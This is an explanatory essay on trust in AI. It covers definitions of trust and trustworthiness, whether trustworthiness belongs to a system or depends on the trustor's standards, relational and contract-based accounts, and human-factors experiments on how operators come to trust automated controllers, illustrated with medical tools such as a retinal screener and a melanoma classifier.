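# Trust in AI: whether it depends on who is trusting, and how signs of trustworthiness can be checked

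## What trust in an AI system means

Researchers on trust in artificial intelligence (AI) study when people and organisations are willing to depend on an AI system, and whether they have good reason to. They include psychologists, philosophers, management scholars and engineers, and they took most of their concepts from older studies of trust between people and of trust in machines such as autopilots. Governments and companies more often speak of "trustworthy AI", as though trustworthiness were a feature that a developer could build in. The European Commission's guidelines, for example, describe a trustworthy system as lawful, ethical and robust (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026, *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*).

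A hospital might adopt an AI tool for diagnosing eye disease, such as IDx-DR, which reached US clinics in 2018. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye caused by diabetes. Part of its appeal is convenience. Michele Birch, a family doctor and a principal investigator in the clinical trial, said in an announcement on the University of Iowa Research Park's site (2018) that she could now do the exam in her own office.

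At least six parties have to decide whether to trust such a tool. The doctor decides whether to act on its result, the patient whether to accept an all-clear, the hospital whether to buy it, the developer whether to vouch for it, the regulator whether to allow it on the market, and the insurer whether to cover the losses if it fails. Their risks differ. If the tool misses a case, the patient could lose their sight and the hospital could face a lawsuit.

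There is disagreement over who should be liable when medical AI fails. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, said that healthcare providers are liable in most US states when something goes wrong with an AI tool (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). He also described a "standoff" between hospitals and leading AI developers over who will be responsible for AI agents, which are systems that act with some independence. The American Medical Association wants doctors, developers and healthcare organisations each to have distinct responsibilities (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has already obtained malpractice insurance (Tanner, 2026).

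The patient may not know there is anything to decide. Clinicians and executives still debate whether hospitals should tell patients about AI in their care (Bruce, 2026, *Should hospitals tell patients when AI is involved in their care?*).

### Two definitions

Most research on trust in AI starts from one of two definitions. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which is about people at work, defines trust as the willingness of one party (the trustor) to be vulnerable to the actions of another (the trustee) because the trustor expects the trustee to do something that matters to the trustor. The trustor must be willing "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party".

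In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See extended the idea to autopilots, factory controllers and other machinery. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability".

Both definitions require the trustor to have something to lose, to be uncertain of the outcome, and to expect the trustee to do what is needed. A hospital that knew in advance which readings were wrong, for example, would not need to trust the tool. Mayer and colleagues, following the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, add that the trustor must recognise the risk. On that view, a patient who has never heard of the software does not trust it, though the patient may well trust the doctor who uses it.

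Lee and See define trust as an attitude, while Mayer and colleagues define it as a willingness, which is closer to an intention. Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024) argue in *Trust Us* that this difference causes much of the field's confusion, and that the two accounts agree once the terms are clear. A person forms a view of how good the system is, weighs that view against the risks of the situation, and is then willing or unwilling to depend on the system. Wisniewski and colleagues propose calling the favourable view "perceived trustworthiness" and keeping "trust" for the willingness. This convention is sensible and fits Mayer and colleagues' older definition.

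The clause about monitoring also matters, because the more a trustor can check, the less the trustor generally has to take on trust. If the hospital pays an eye specialist to re-read every photograph, it is using the tool but taking very little risk, and Mayer and colleagues would call this cooperation without trust. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes someone who trusts a friend to drive straight home, then secretly follows the friend's car the whole way. That person no longer seems to be trusting the friend. Some precautions do leave trust intact. For example, a parent who buys extra insurance before lending a teenager the car still trusts the teenager.

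(Some philosophers object that people can only rely on a machine and never, strictly speaking, trust it.)

### From trustworthiness to reliance

Everyday talk about trust mixes up four distinct things. *Actual trustworthiness* is how well a system meets the standards that apply to a given task. *Perceived trustworthiness* is how well a trustor believes the system meets them. *Trust* is the willingness to be vulnerable, and *reliance* is the behaviour of using the system or following its advice. Each normally contributes to the next, in a chain set out in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025), but this can fail at any step.

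People can distrust a system that deserves their trust. Lee and See cite operators in paper mills who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit the controllers could have brought. People can also trust a system more than they should. If a clinic fed the retinal tool pictures from a camera it had never been tested with, the tool's accuracy might fall while the screen looked the same as before.

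Someone can also think well of a system without trusting it. Wisniewski and colleagues give the example of a driver who says the car's navigation system is good at finding the best route in rush hour but stays on the usual road. The driver may prefer a route whose risks are familiar. People also differ in their general readiness to trust others, which Mayer and colleagues call "propensity to trust", so two doctors with the same opinion of a tool's accuracy could differ in how far they would let it decide for them.

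When people trust a system but don't rely on it, the reason is often their circumstances. Lee and See describe operators who trust the automation and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Schlicker and colleagues point out that people who trust a system may also do the job themselves when a mistake would have very serious consequences.

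Reliance can also exist without trust. Mayer and colleagues imagine an employee who works smoothly with a coworker they distrust, because a powerful manager would punish the coworker for any betrayal. Schlicker and colleagues observe that time pressure and the wish to conform can also produce behaviour that merely looks like trust. Doctors may face legal pressure as well. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that researchers found such doctors could be in greater danger of losing a malpractice suit. A doctor who thinks the tool is wrong might therefore follow it because overruling it looks more dangerous, though the finding does not show that doctors actually do this.

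These gaps make the evidence on trust hard to interpret. Usage figures measure reliance, so if every doctor in a hospital follows the tool, they may trust it or may merely be cautious. Everett and colleagues point out that many questionnaires mix questions about trust ("Do you trust ChatGPT?") with questions about perceived trustworthiness ("Is ChatGPT reliable?"). What people report can also differ from what they do. In a cross-cultural study described by Everett and colleagues, participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet changed their judgements about equally on the advice of either.

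### What trust rests on

Mayer and colleagues reviewed earlier explanations of why a trustor sees a trustee as trustworthy, some of which listed as many as ten characteristics, and reduced them to ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within a particular domain. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the trustor, aside from any selfish profit motive. Integrity is keeping to principles that the trustor finds acceptable.

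Under that definition, a company that consistently put profit before everything else would be keeping to a principle, but only a trustor who accepted that principle would see the company as having integrity. So even integrity, which appears to be a fixed trait of the trustee, depends partly on who is judging.

Mayer and colleagues use a junior employee and a possible mentor to show that the three can vary separately. The mentor may be brilliant and scrupulously honest but have no particular attachment to the employee. The employee might then hesitate to confess a mistake, since the mentor could use the information in a way that helps the company but hurts the employee. A kind mentor who does not know how the company works could also seriously damage the employee's career.

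Lee and See looked for machine equivalents of the qualities that make people trustworthy and settled on performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it).

| Ground of trust in a person | Counterpart in automation | What the hospital might ask about the retinal tool |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance | How often does it find the disease, and how often does it raise a false alarm? |
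| Integrity | Process | Does it reach its results by a method that suits these patients and these images? |
| Benevolence | Purpose | What did the developer build it to do, and does that match what the hospital and its patients want? |

Ability and performance match closely, but the other two pairs match more loosely. A person of integrity acts on principles that others can learn and predict, and Lee and See expected operators to trust automation more when they could understand its algorithms. It was reasonable to ask that a factory controller be understandable, but the internal workings of many current AI systems are much harder to understand. Tanner reports that Anderson worried about AI agents partly because clinicians may not know why an agent made a particular decision.

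Benevolence is the hardest to apply to automation, because it depends on intentions. Lee and See accept that automation has no intentions of its own, but argue that it embodies those of its designers because they build it for a purpose. If so, a hospital asking about a tool's purpose is asking about the company that made it, and accuracy figures can't answer that question. For example, a developer could tune a tool to send as many patients as possible to expensive follow-up appointments. The tool might catch nearly every case of the disease and still work against the interests of the patients it examined.

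How much each ground for trust matters seems to depend on the system. Everett and colleagues cite a study of 20 AI systems in which both performance and moral qualities were associated with overall trust. Performance was the stronger indicator for systems such as Google Maps, and morality for systems such as autonomous killer drones. A medical tool plausibly falls in between, though that is a guess.

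### Trusting a system to do something

Philosophers distinguish two-place trust, "A trusts B" ("I trust my neighbour"), from three-place trust, "A trusts B to do X" ("I trust my neighbour to water my plants"). In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone who trusts a neighbour to water their plants might not trust the same neighbour to look after a child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* lists variants of the three-place form in which A trusts B with something valuable or within a certain domain.

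Most philosophers who have written on the subject treat the three-place form as basic and think general trust in someone grows out of many particular cases. A few disagree. Paul Faulkner argues that an infant trusts its mother without having any task in mind, and Jacopo Domenicucci and Richard Holton compare trust to love and friendship, which nobody would analyse in terms of a list of services. These arguments are reasonable for families and friends, but they have much less force for a hospital buying software, because the hospital has a task in mind.

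Management scholars and psychologists also specify what someone or something is trusted to do. Mayer and colleagues wrote that the question "Do you trust them?" needs the qualification "trust them to do what?" Everett and colleagues ask the equivalent question about AI, "Trust which AI to do what?" They cite a global survey of 48,340 people in which almost half said they were willing to trust AI overall. Respondents were more willing to trust AI in healthcare than generative AI or AI for managing staff, so the overall figure would be a poor guide to any particular use.

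For an AI system, it helps to add a place for the circumstances, so that A trusts B to do X *in situation C*, because the same software can do the same task well in one setting and badly in another. Regulators already write their decisions more or less in this form. For example, the decision on IDx-DR by the FDA, the US agency that regulates medical devices, covers the automatic detection of more than mild diabetic retinopathy (X) in adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, using the Topcon NW400 camera (C). The announcement on the University of Iowa Research Park's site gives the minimum age as 22. That wording does not cover children, other eye diseases or other manufacturers' cameras.

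The longer form matters for verification because nobody can design a test for the bare claim that a system is trustworthy. A clinic can test whether IDx-DR detects the disease in the patients the FDA specified, using the camera it specified, but a good result would not show how well the tool performs under other conditions.

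## Whether trustworthiness belongs to the system or to a relationship

The claim "this tool is trustworthy for detecting melanoma in adults" specifies a task and a setting, but not who would rely on the tool. Researchers disagree about whether it should. Some treat trustworthiness as a property of the system, much as a bridge has a load limit. Others think it depends on what the person relying on the system needs, or on how the people behind the system treat those who depend on it. Some philosophers think nobody can trust an AI system at all. Separating facts about a system from the question of whether they are good enough for someone reduces much of this disagreement, but the dispute over who must answer for a failure is harder to resolve.

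### A property of the system

The European Commission's guidelines are the best-known example of the property view. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) lists their seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. Each requirement breaks down into factors such as accuracy or resilience to attack. Much of the list's appeal is that a developer can work through it and an inspector can check the result.

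The idea of trustworthiness has less legal force than its prominence suggests. Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Trust in Responsible AI* that the word "trustworthiness" appears in only two articles of the EU's AI Act, one stating the Act's purpose and one on voluntary codes of conduct.

Many researchers treat trustworthiness as a property of the system. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026), a paper about AI agents that write code, does so explicitly.

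The best argument that trustworthiness belongs to the trustee is that trustors can be wrong. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, recall the case of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her, but their trust did not make her trustworthy. People also make the opposite mistake, as when prejudice leads them to dismiss an honest, competent speaker. In both cases, something about the trustee makes the trustor's attitude right or wrong.

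Carter, in *Trust and Trustworthiness*, cites the philosophers Christoph Kelp and Mona Simion, who define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, whatever the motive. A machine could come fairly close to meeting that definition if its obligations were just what its developer had promised it would do.

A list of properties doesn't specify how much of each is enough, such as how accurate a system must be, or how to define terms like "fairness". Jacovi and colleagues point out that there are several formal measures of fairness and that no system can satisfy them all. Tropmann-Frick and colleagues add that making a system fairer between groups may make it less fair between individuals, and that making it more robust may reduce its accuracy. Someone has to choose among these measures and trade-offs, and another person could reasonably choose differently.

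In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences. They found that the research often emphasised technical precision at the expense of social and ethical questions, and concluded that trustworthiness is a contested concept "shaped by those with the power to define it". This objection does not refute the argument from error, since Alemi had no medical degree by anyone's standard, but it does show that the standard for trustworthiness comes from outside the system.

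### A match between a system and a standard

Schlicker and colleagues define a system's actual trustworthiness as the degree to which its characteristics meet a given trustor's standards, for a particular task at a particular time. *System characteristics* are everything that anyone could in principle know about the system, including its accuracy on a particular data set, its training data, its interface, and the company that made it. They picture the trustor's *individual standards* as a list of requirements.

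In one of their examples, a novice and an expert in medical diagnosis each ask whether a system would produce better results than they would on their own. The novice might accept a system with 85% accuracy, while the expert might insist on 95%. A system with 90% accuracy is then trustworthy for the novice but not for the expert, although both have read the same figure correctly. If each of them followed the system, the novice's diagnoses would improve and the expert's would get worse.

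In another example, the standard stays the same and the performance varies. Two patients, one with light skin and one with dark skin, want a melanoma classifier (a program that judges whether a mark on the skin is cancerous) to be at least 90% accurate. It is 95% accurate on light skin and 80% accurate on dark skin, so it meets the standard only for the first patient.

| Trustor | Accuracy required | Accuracy for this trustor | Does it meet the standard? |
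|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 85% | 90% (supposed) | Yes |
| Expert | 95% | 90% (supposed) | No |
| Patient with light skin | 90% | 95% | Yes |
| Patient with dark skin | 90% | 80% | No |

A single overall accuracy figure would hide the problem. If two thirds of the test images showed light skin, the classifier's overall accuracy would be exactly 90%, which would seem high enough for both patients.

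The example of the novice and the expert is a stronger objection to the property view than the melanoma example. Someone who holds that view can answer the melanoma example by describing the system more fully, because "80% accurate on dark skin" is a fact about the classifier. But in the other example, no further detail about the system will show whether 90% is enough, because that depends on how good the user already is.

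Standards also differ because people have different goals, values and laws. Schlicker and colleagues imagine that Alice and Bob both want a system to be fair. Alice means that it should treat everyone equally, and Bob means that people who contribute more should receive more. They could agree that the system must be fair without noticing that they mean different things. A certification body in the EU might also reject a system that its American counterpart would accept. Schlicker and colleagues conclude that a system has as many "actual trustworthinesses" as it has trustors.

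On this account, a system's trustworthiness can change even if the software stays the same. A program that detects a virus may become less accurate if the virus mutates, and a tool that was once good enough for a trainee doctor may no longer be if the trainee becomes more skilled.

### Whether lower standards make a system more trustworthy

Under this definition, a trustor who lowers their standards increases the system's actual trustworthiness, an awkward consequence that Schlicker and colleagues accept. Suppose an advertisement convinces the patient with dark skin that 75% is excellent for this sort of tool. The classifier now meets her standard, though it still gets 20 in every 100 cases wrong for people like her. By the same reasoning, a company could make its product more trustworthy by persuading customers to expect less of it, which seems wrong.

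Lowering a standard is sometimes reasonable, though. Schlicker and colleagues have in mind people who expect machines to be nearly perfect. A doctor might reject a tool that is 95% accurate because of the remaining 5%, then learn that specialists are only 90% accurate. That doctor has a good reason to relax the standard, because it ruled out a tool that would have helped all along.

The doctor has learned something about what would serve the patients, while the woman who saw the advertisement has learned nothing about her own needs, which are the same as before. Schlicker and colleagues' definition does not distinguish between the two changes.

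A harder case is a patient who lowers her standard because she can't get an appointment with a dermatologist. Schlicker and colleagues say a person's standards depend partly on their alternatives, and it may well be sensible for her to use a tool that is 80% accurate if she would otherwise have nothing. But it would be odd to say that a shortage of dermatologists had made the tool more trustworthy. It seems more accurate to say that she has good reason to rely on the tool but still shouldn't trust it very far.

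One repair is to judge a system by the standards a trustor has good reason to hold, given their goals and what they stand to lose, rather than the standards they happen to hold. Schlicker and colleagues partly do this by saying that individual standards are "not arbitrary", because they refer to a common understanding of what trustworthiness involves. That limits the standards to certain qualities, such as accuracy or privacy, but doesn't determine how much of each quality a system should have.

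The repair requires somebody to judge which standards a person has reason to hold, and that judge could be mistaken or overbearing. Regulators already make such judgements whenever they set a minimum that patients can't waive. The risk seems worth accepting, because otherwise calling a system untrustworthy would not warn anyone whose expectations were already low.

Schlicker and colleagues describe actual trustworthiness as "always subjective", meaning relative to the trustor's standards. "Relative" is the better word. A dose of paracetamol can be safe for an adult and dangerous for a toddler, but its safety isn't a matter of opinion. Similarly, the expert can agree that the diagnostic system is trustworthy for the novice. A novice who believes that a system is 85% accurate when it is 70% accurate is wrong by the novice's own standard.

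Several facts are therefore the same for everyone, including the classifier's accuracy on a given set of images, the gap between its results on light and dark skin, the data its developers used and the identity of the company behind it. Whether a fact meets a *stated* standard is also the same for everyone, since 80% falls short of a 90% requirement no matter who compares them. Trustors differ in which requirement applies to them and which facts about the system are relevant to their case.

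This preserves most of the property view. A regulator's claim that a system is trustworthy can be objective, provided the regulator says which standard the system meets. A patient then has to ask whether that standard is high enough for her.

### Trust between people, through the AI

Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, object to the property view on moral grounds. They argue that the EU's framework treats trust as something developers can design and regulators certify, and that it neglects how people come to trust and what trusting is like for them. They see trust as a relationship that carries obligations, including honesty, commitment, responsiveness and respect. They propose thinking of trust in AI as trust in relationships that AI mediates. A patient who uses a melanoma classifier, for example, has an indirect relationship with its developers, the clinic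 and the lawmakers who allowed the classifier.

Amugongo and colleagues draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which relationships with others make someone a person. For developers, this would mean working with a community over the long term and recording whom they consulted and how they considered those people's values. Amugongo and colleagues also cite Cornelius Ewuoso, who argues that opaque medical AI leaves gaps in communication between doctors and patients, in responsibility, and in patients' ability to make informed decisions. On this view, explaining the algorithm is necessary but does not close all three gaps.

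The relational view is most persuasive when it explains why people might reasonably distrust a system that passes every test. A community that has lived with surveillance or discrimination may have good reason to be wary of an institution's AI, however well the system complies with the rules. For example, a medical classifier's accuracy doesn't show whether the clinic using it will pass patients' photographs to an insurer.

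Some people describe trust in ways that fit this view. *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (2025), a survey of concepts of trust among Africans, reports that many respondents described trust in relational terms such as "respect for dignity". One described it as "being able to turn my back to someone holding a weapon".

However, a good relationship doesn't make a tool accurate. Developers could consult a community for years, keep every promise and still produce a classifier that gets one in five cases on dark skin wrong. Durán and Pozzi raise a related problem for the philosopher Margit Sutrop, who holds that trust in AI is really trust in the people and institutions responsible for it. Many AI systems learn and adapt, so it isn't always clear how far their developers could have foreseen a failure. A patient might therefore be seriously misdiagnosed even though nobody wronged her.

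Amugongo and colleagues also call trustworthiness a relation that people "do or experience", rather than a property a system can have by meeting standards. This appears to conflate trust with trustworthiness. Trust may well be a relationship, but the classifier's error rate is a property of the classifier, and patients need to know it.

In *Trust and distrust in institutions and governance*, Alfano and Huijts describe the philosopher Karen Jones's account of trustworthiness, which includes both competence and relationships. For Jones, B is trustworthy towards A in some domain if B is competent in that domain and would treat the fact that A is counting on B as "a compelling reason" to do what A is counting on B to do. B can therefore be trustworthy towards one person and not another. For example, a doctor might be equally skilled with all patients but take only some patients' complaints seriously.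 The patients all want the same thing from the doctor, so the difference in trustworthiness comes from how the doctor responds to them rather than from their standards.

Jones adds that it is inefficient for someone to be trustworthy if nobody can tell. People who need help have to guess whom to ask or manage alone, and the trustworthy person misses out on the credit and resources that trust brings. She therefore calls B *richly* trustworthy towards A if A can count on B for at least something, and B is willing and able to signal reliably what that is. Alfano and Huijts extend the idea from one partner to people in general, and apply it to companies and public institutions. An institution can be more or less richly trustworthy, depending on whom it responds to, in which domains, and how much weight it gives to their dependence on it.

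The developer of a melanoma classifier can treat a patient's dependence on the tool as a reason to act, which the classifier itself cannot do. Suppose the developer knows about the 80% figure and prominently warns patients with dark skin not to depend on the result. The tool would be no more accurate and would still fail the 90% standard, but the developer would have told those patients what they could and couldn't count on, which is what Jones's rich trustworthiness requires. A developer who advertised only the overall figure of 90% would fail those patients, even though the figure is true.

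### Whether anyone can trust an AI system

Some philosophers think that calling AI "trustworthy" is a category mistake, meaning that it applies the concept to the wrong kind of thing. Everett and colleagues quote one critic who calls trust in AI "conceptual nonsense" and others who insist that "people trust people, not technology".

The argument begins with the difference between trusting and merely relying. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Katherine Hawley, in which a shelf gives way under a vase. The owner may be disappointed, but it would be strange to feel betrayed. Annette Baier thinks the difference is that when you trust people, you count on them to act out of goodwill towards you. Hawley thinks it is commitment. In another of her examples, someone regularly eats the leftovers of a colleague who brings too much lunch. The first person relies on those leftovers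 but has no complaint if one day there aren't any. If the two had made plans to eat together, the first person might fairly expect an apology.

If trust requires goodwill or commitment from the trusted party, people can rely on an AI system but cannot trust it, because it has no goodwill and makes no commitments of its own. Durán and Pozzi report that Mark Ryan would replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" or drop the term. Tropmann-Frick and colleagues also prefer "reliable AI", and keep "trust" for the people who design, develop and deploy it.

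These critics also worry about blame. Joanna Bryson, whom Durán and Pozzi cite, warns that companies could try to escape liability by pointing to a system's autonomy. Hospitals and AI developers are already arguing about who should pay when medical AI fails.

Some philosophers think trust doesn't require the possibility of betrayal. Paul Faulkner recognises a "predictive" kind of trust, which is relying on someone and believing they will do what is needed. If that belief turns out false, the right response is disappointment, but Faulkner still counts the attitude as trust. People can have this attitude towards a machine. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman also leave goodwill out of their definition of trust at work, which is a willingness to be vulnerable.

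Others argue that AI systems have enough agency to be trusted. Durán and Pozzi describe an argument by Starke and colleagues about the "Berlin key", which its user cannot remove from the lock without locking the door. Because the key helps enforce a rule, Starke and colleagues call it an agent in a minimal sense, and they argue that an AI system can be one too. Durán and Pozzi doubt that such agency is enough for responsibility, and they seem to be right, since nobody would hold the key responsible for a burglary.

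Jones's position falls between these camps. She wrote in 1996 that people can rely on machinery, but that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted". She counts firms and government bodies as having wills of their own, so a patient could trust or distrust the company behind a classifier, whether or not the classifier itself is an agent.

### Trust as reliance on a contract

Jacovi and colleagues base their account on what the system is supposed to do rather than on goodwill. They use the word *contract* for any behaviour that a user counts on, such as classifying a certain kind of image accurately or not discriminating by race. An AI model is "trustworthy to" a contract if it can keep that contract. A person trusts the model to keep the contract if they believe it can and accept being vulnerable to what it does. The contract includes the context, so keeping it for one population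 doesn't count as keeping it for another.

Their account shows why accuracy alone can be a poor guide. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly only half the time, no better than a coin toss, and an explanation then reveals that it is usually right about some groups of people and usually wrong about others. Its overall accuracy hasn't changed, but users can now tell when to depend on it.

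Jacovi and colleagues also separate warranted from unwarranted trust by looking at the cause. Someone might trust a model because it has a polished interface. The model might even be good, because a company that can afford a fine interface can often afford a good model. The trust is still unwarranted, because the user would have trusted a bad model with the same interface. They suggest a test with three steps:

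1. Measure how much people trust the model.
2. Make the model better or worse.
3. Measure their trust again.

The more people's trust follows the change, the more of it is warranted. This is useful because it lets researchers test a philosophical distinction by experiment, though Jacovi and colleagues say methods for evaluating warranted trust are underdeveloped.

The contract account gives "trustworthy AI" a clear meaning without supposing that machines have motives. It also avoids the problem with lowered standards, because a user who starts to expect less doesn't change the contract. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) develops the account by grouping all of a system's contracts into a "trustworthiness profile", and notes that the system's designers typically specify these contracts. But a patient may need something the designers never promised.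 Jacovi and colleagues recognize that users may assume a contract the developer doesn't intend to uphold, and they ask developers to state their contracts explicitly.

It is less clear that the account answers the philosophers who call trust in AI a category mistake. Jacovi and colleagues say "reliance" is the wrong word because people attribute intentions to AI, but they also say AI has no real intentions. A critic can reply that a mistaken belief about a machine doesn't turn reliance into trust, just as believing a shelf is loyal doesn't create a relationship with it.

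The way people talk about AI has a similar weakness as evidence. Everett and colleagues describe a 2026 preprint in which participants thought it made sense to speak of trusting an AI, but not the moon or a number. In *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI*, one respondent, an IT analyst, spoke of "whomever or whatever I entrust with my information". Starke and colleagues argue that if a word's meaning is generally its use, trust covers much more than relationships between people.

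Hatherley (2025) replies in *Data over dialogue* that people often use "jealousy" and "envy" interchangeably, but this doesn't make them the same thing. He is right that common usage cannot show that AI is a proper object of trust. The evidence still counts against the stronger claim that the phrase is nonsense, since ordinary speakers seem to know what they mean by it. But Everett and colleagues also report that the participants thought AI can have good intentions. If the critics are right that it can't, the participants may have been making the mistake the critics worry about.

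Replacing "trustworthy" with "reliable" would not settle much. A hospital would still need to ask whether the classifier was reliable enough, for which patients and on what evidence, and the tool would still be 80% accurate for the patient with dark skin. The choice of word matters more after a failure. If the classifier missed her melanoma, the software could not owe her an explanation, but she could reasonably ask whether the developer and the clinic knew about the 80% figure.

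## How operators come to trust automation

Much of the research on how trust in machines grows and fades concerns people who supervise them, such as pilots and industrial plant operators. It belongs to human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. Bainbridge (1983) described the irony that designers may automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, and then expect the same operator to take over when conditions become abnormal.

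An operator has to judge when to leave an automated system alone. Lee and See describe a malfunction in the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

### Experiments in a simulated dairy

In *Trust in automation. Part II*, Muir and Moray (1996) studied trust by asking people to run a simulated plant that pasteurised milk. Jieun Lee (2020) later rebuilt the plant on a laptop and described the task in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*. Raw milk flows from a vat through a pump to a heater. Milk that leaves the heater at 70 to 85 degrees Celsius counts as output. Hotter milk burns and goes to waste, and cooler milk returns to the vat. The operator tries to produce as much as possible without letting the vat run empty. The operator must control the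 heater manually, but can either type in a pump rate or leave the pump to an automatic controller.

Muir and Moray's operators were six male engineering students. After training, they worked with nine versions of the pump. The pump either delivered the requested rate exactly, missed it by a constant amount or missed it by a varying amount. Its display was either accurate, wrong by a constant amount or wrong by a varying amount. After each run, the students rated how much they trusted the pump.

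Muir and Moray found that operators trusted automation most when it was accurate, less when its error was constant, and least when the error varied. This makes sense, because an operator can allow for a pump that always delivers 10% too much. They also found that operators used automation they trusted, did the job by hand when they distrusted it, and monitored it less the more they trusted it.

Muir and Moray found a strong correlation between trust and use of the automation, but their widely cited result came from only six students. Jieun Lee's two repeats, each with 12 students in Japan, only partly support it. The correlation was 0.31 in the first repeat (where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) and 0.09 in the second, too small to distinguish from zero. Operators left the pump on automatic 12% of the time in the original experiment, compared with 64% and 27% in the repeats.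 Jieun Lee suggests that people had become more used to automation since the 1980s. That may be part of the explanation, but it can't account for the large difference between the two repeats, which were only a year or two apart.

The repeats also differed from the original on how trust develops. Muir had expected operators to base their trust first on predictability (the pump behaves consistently), then on dependability (they can count on it to do its job) and finally on faith that it will cope with new situations. Muir and Moray found the reverse order, with faith the best predictor of trust at the start. Jieun Lee found that dependability was the best predictor at almost every stage. Operators' ratings of these qualities overlapped heavily in the original and in the first repeat, so I am wary of any fixed sequence.

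John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reported four more experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant. His review with See summarises what happened when the equipment developed faults. After a temporary fault, trust fell and then recovered over several runs. With a lasting fault, trust kept falling until operators understood the problem and learned to work around it. A fault in one automatic controller did not reduce trust in similar controllers that worked independently.

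Lee and See report that a simple equation describes these changes fairly well. In a step-by-step version, trust after the next run is *T* + *k*(*T\** − *T*), where *T* is current trust, *T\** is the level at which trust would eventually settle, and *k* is the fraction of the gap between them that closes with each run. Suppose a fault lowers the settling level from 80 to 40 and half the gap closes each time. Trust then falls from 80 to 60, 50 and 45 over the next three runs. The biggest change comes first, but an operator could trust the machine too much for several runs after it breaks, or too little after someone repairs it.

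Trust may also not recover fully. Once operators switch the pump to manual, they can no longer see how well the automatic controller would have done, so they may not find out that it has improved.

### Trust against self-confidence

Operators tended to use the controller when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in their own skill, so trust alone did not determine whether they used it. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) cites a 1994 paper by Lee and Moray in which operators did not use automation that they trusted less than themselves.

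In John Lee's second experiment, a statistical model based on trust and self-confidence accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in how much operators used three automatic controllers. A third experiment, with different faults, gave similar results. The model also included each operator's standing preference for manual or automatic control, so these figures don't measure the effect of trust alone.

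Jieun Lee's second repeat offers weaker support. When operators trusted the pump more than themselves, they left it on automatic 31% of the time and made about 19 manual adjustments per run. When they were more confident in themselves, they left it on automatic 25% of the time and made about 45 adjustments. Both differences are in the expected direction, but the difference in time on automatic is small.

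This comparison helps explain why people with the same opinion of a machine use it differently. Lee and See describe a study of a car navigation aid in which errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city, where they were confident of finding their own way. A visitor might have had little choice but to follow the aid.

The comparison only leads to good decisions if people judge their own skill accurately, and they often don't. In another experiment that Lee and See describe, the automation was modelled on each participant's own behaviour and performed exactly as well as the participant did, yet participants had more confidence in themselves than in the automation.

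In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, Lee and Moray (1992) found a similar preference for manual control in the simulated dairy. Operators switched to manual when faults made automatic control impossible, but very few switched to automatic when disturbances made manual control difficult. Some carried on by hand until the plant failed catastrophically. The two options took the same number of keystrokes, so effort does not explain the preference.

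### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See's three terms for how well trust fits a machine's abilities include *calibration* and *resolution*. Calibration is how closely the level of trust matches what the machine can do. Resolution is how much trust changes when the machine's capability changes. If an operator trusts a poor machine almost as much as an excellent one, that trust has low resolution.

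*Specificity* is how narrowly trust is tied to particular functions or times. An operator whose trust has high functional specificity trusts each function or mode on its own merits. Trust with high temporal specificity follows moment-to-moment changes in capability, including changes caused by circumstances.

For example, suppose a system is 95% accurate on routine cases and 60% accurate on rare ones, and an operator expects 90% accuracy on both. If one case in seven is rare, the operator looks perfectly calibrated, because the system gets 570 of 600 routine cases and 60 of 100 rare ones right, which is 90% overall. But the operator trusts it 5 percentage points too little on routine cases and 30 points too much on rare ones. Resolution is also poor, because the operator's trust stays the same when accuracy drops by 35 points.

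Suppose the operator working alone would be right 85% of the time on both kinds of case, and knows it. Since 90% is more than 85%, the operator always follows the system.

| What the operator does | Routine cases right (of 600) | Rare cases right (of 100) | Total right (of 700) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the system | 570 | 60 | 630 |
| Always works by hand | 510 | 85 | 595 |
| Follows the system on routine cases only | 570 | 85 | 655 |

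Following the system everywhere is better than ignoring it, but the operator would get another 25 cases right by taking over the rare ones. A general warning that the system makes mistakes could lower the operator's trust to 80%, and the operator would then do everything by hand and get 35 more cases wrong. Visser and colleagues similarly argue that reducing trust across the board also reduces useful reliance, so people need to recognise the particular occasions when they shouldn't rely on the system. In this example, the operator would need to spot a rare case before acting on the system's answer.

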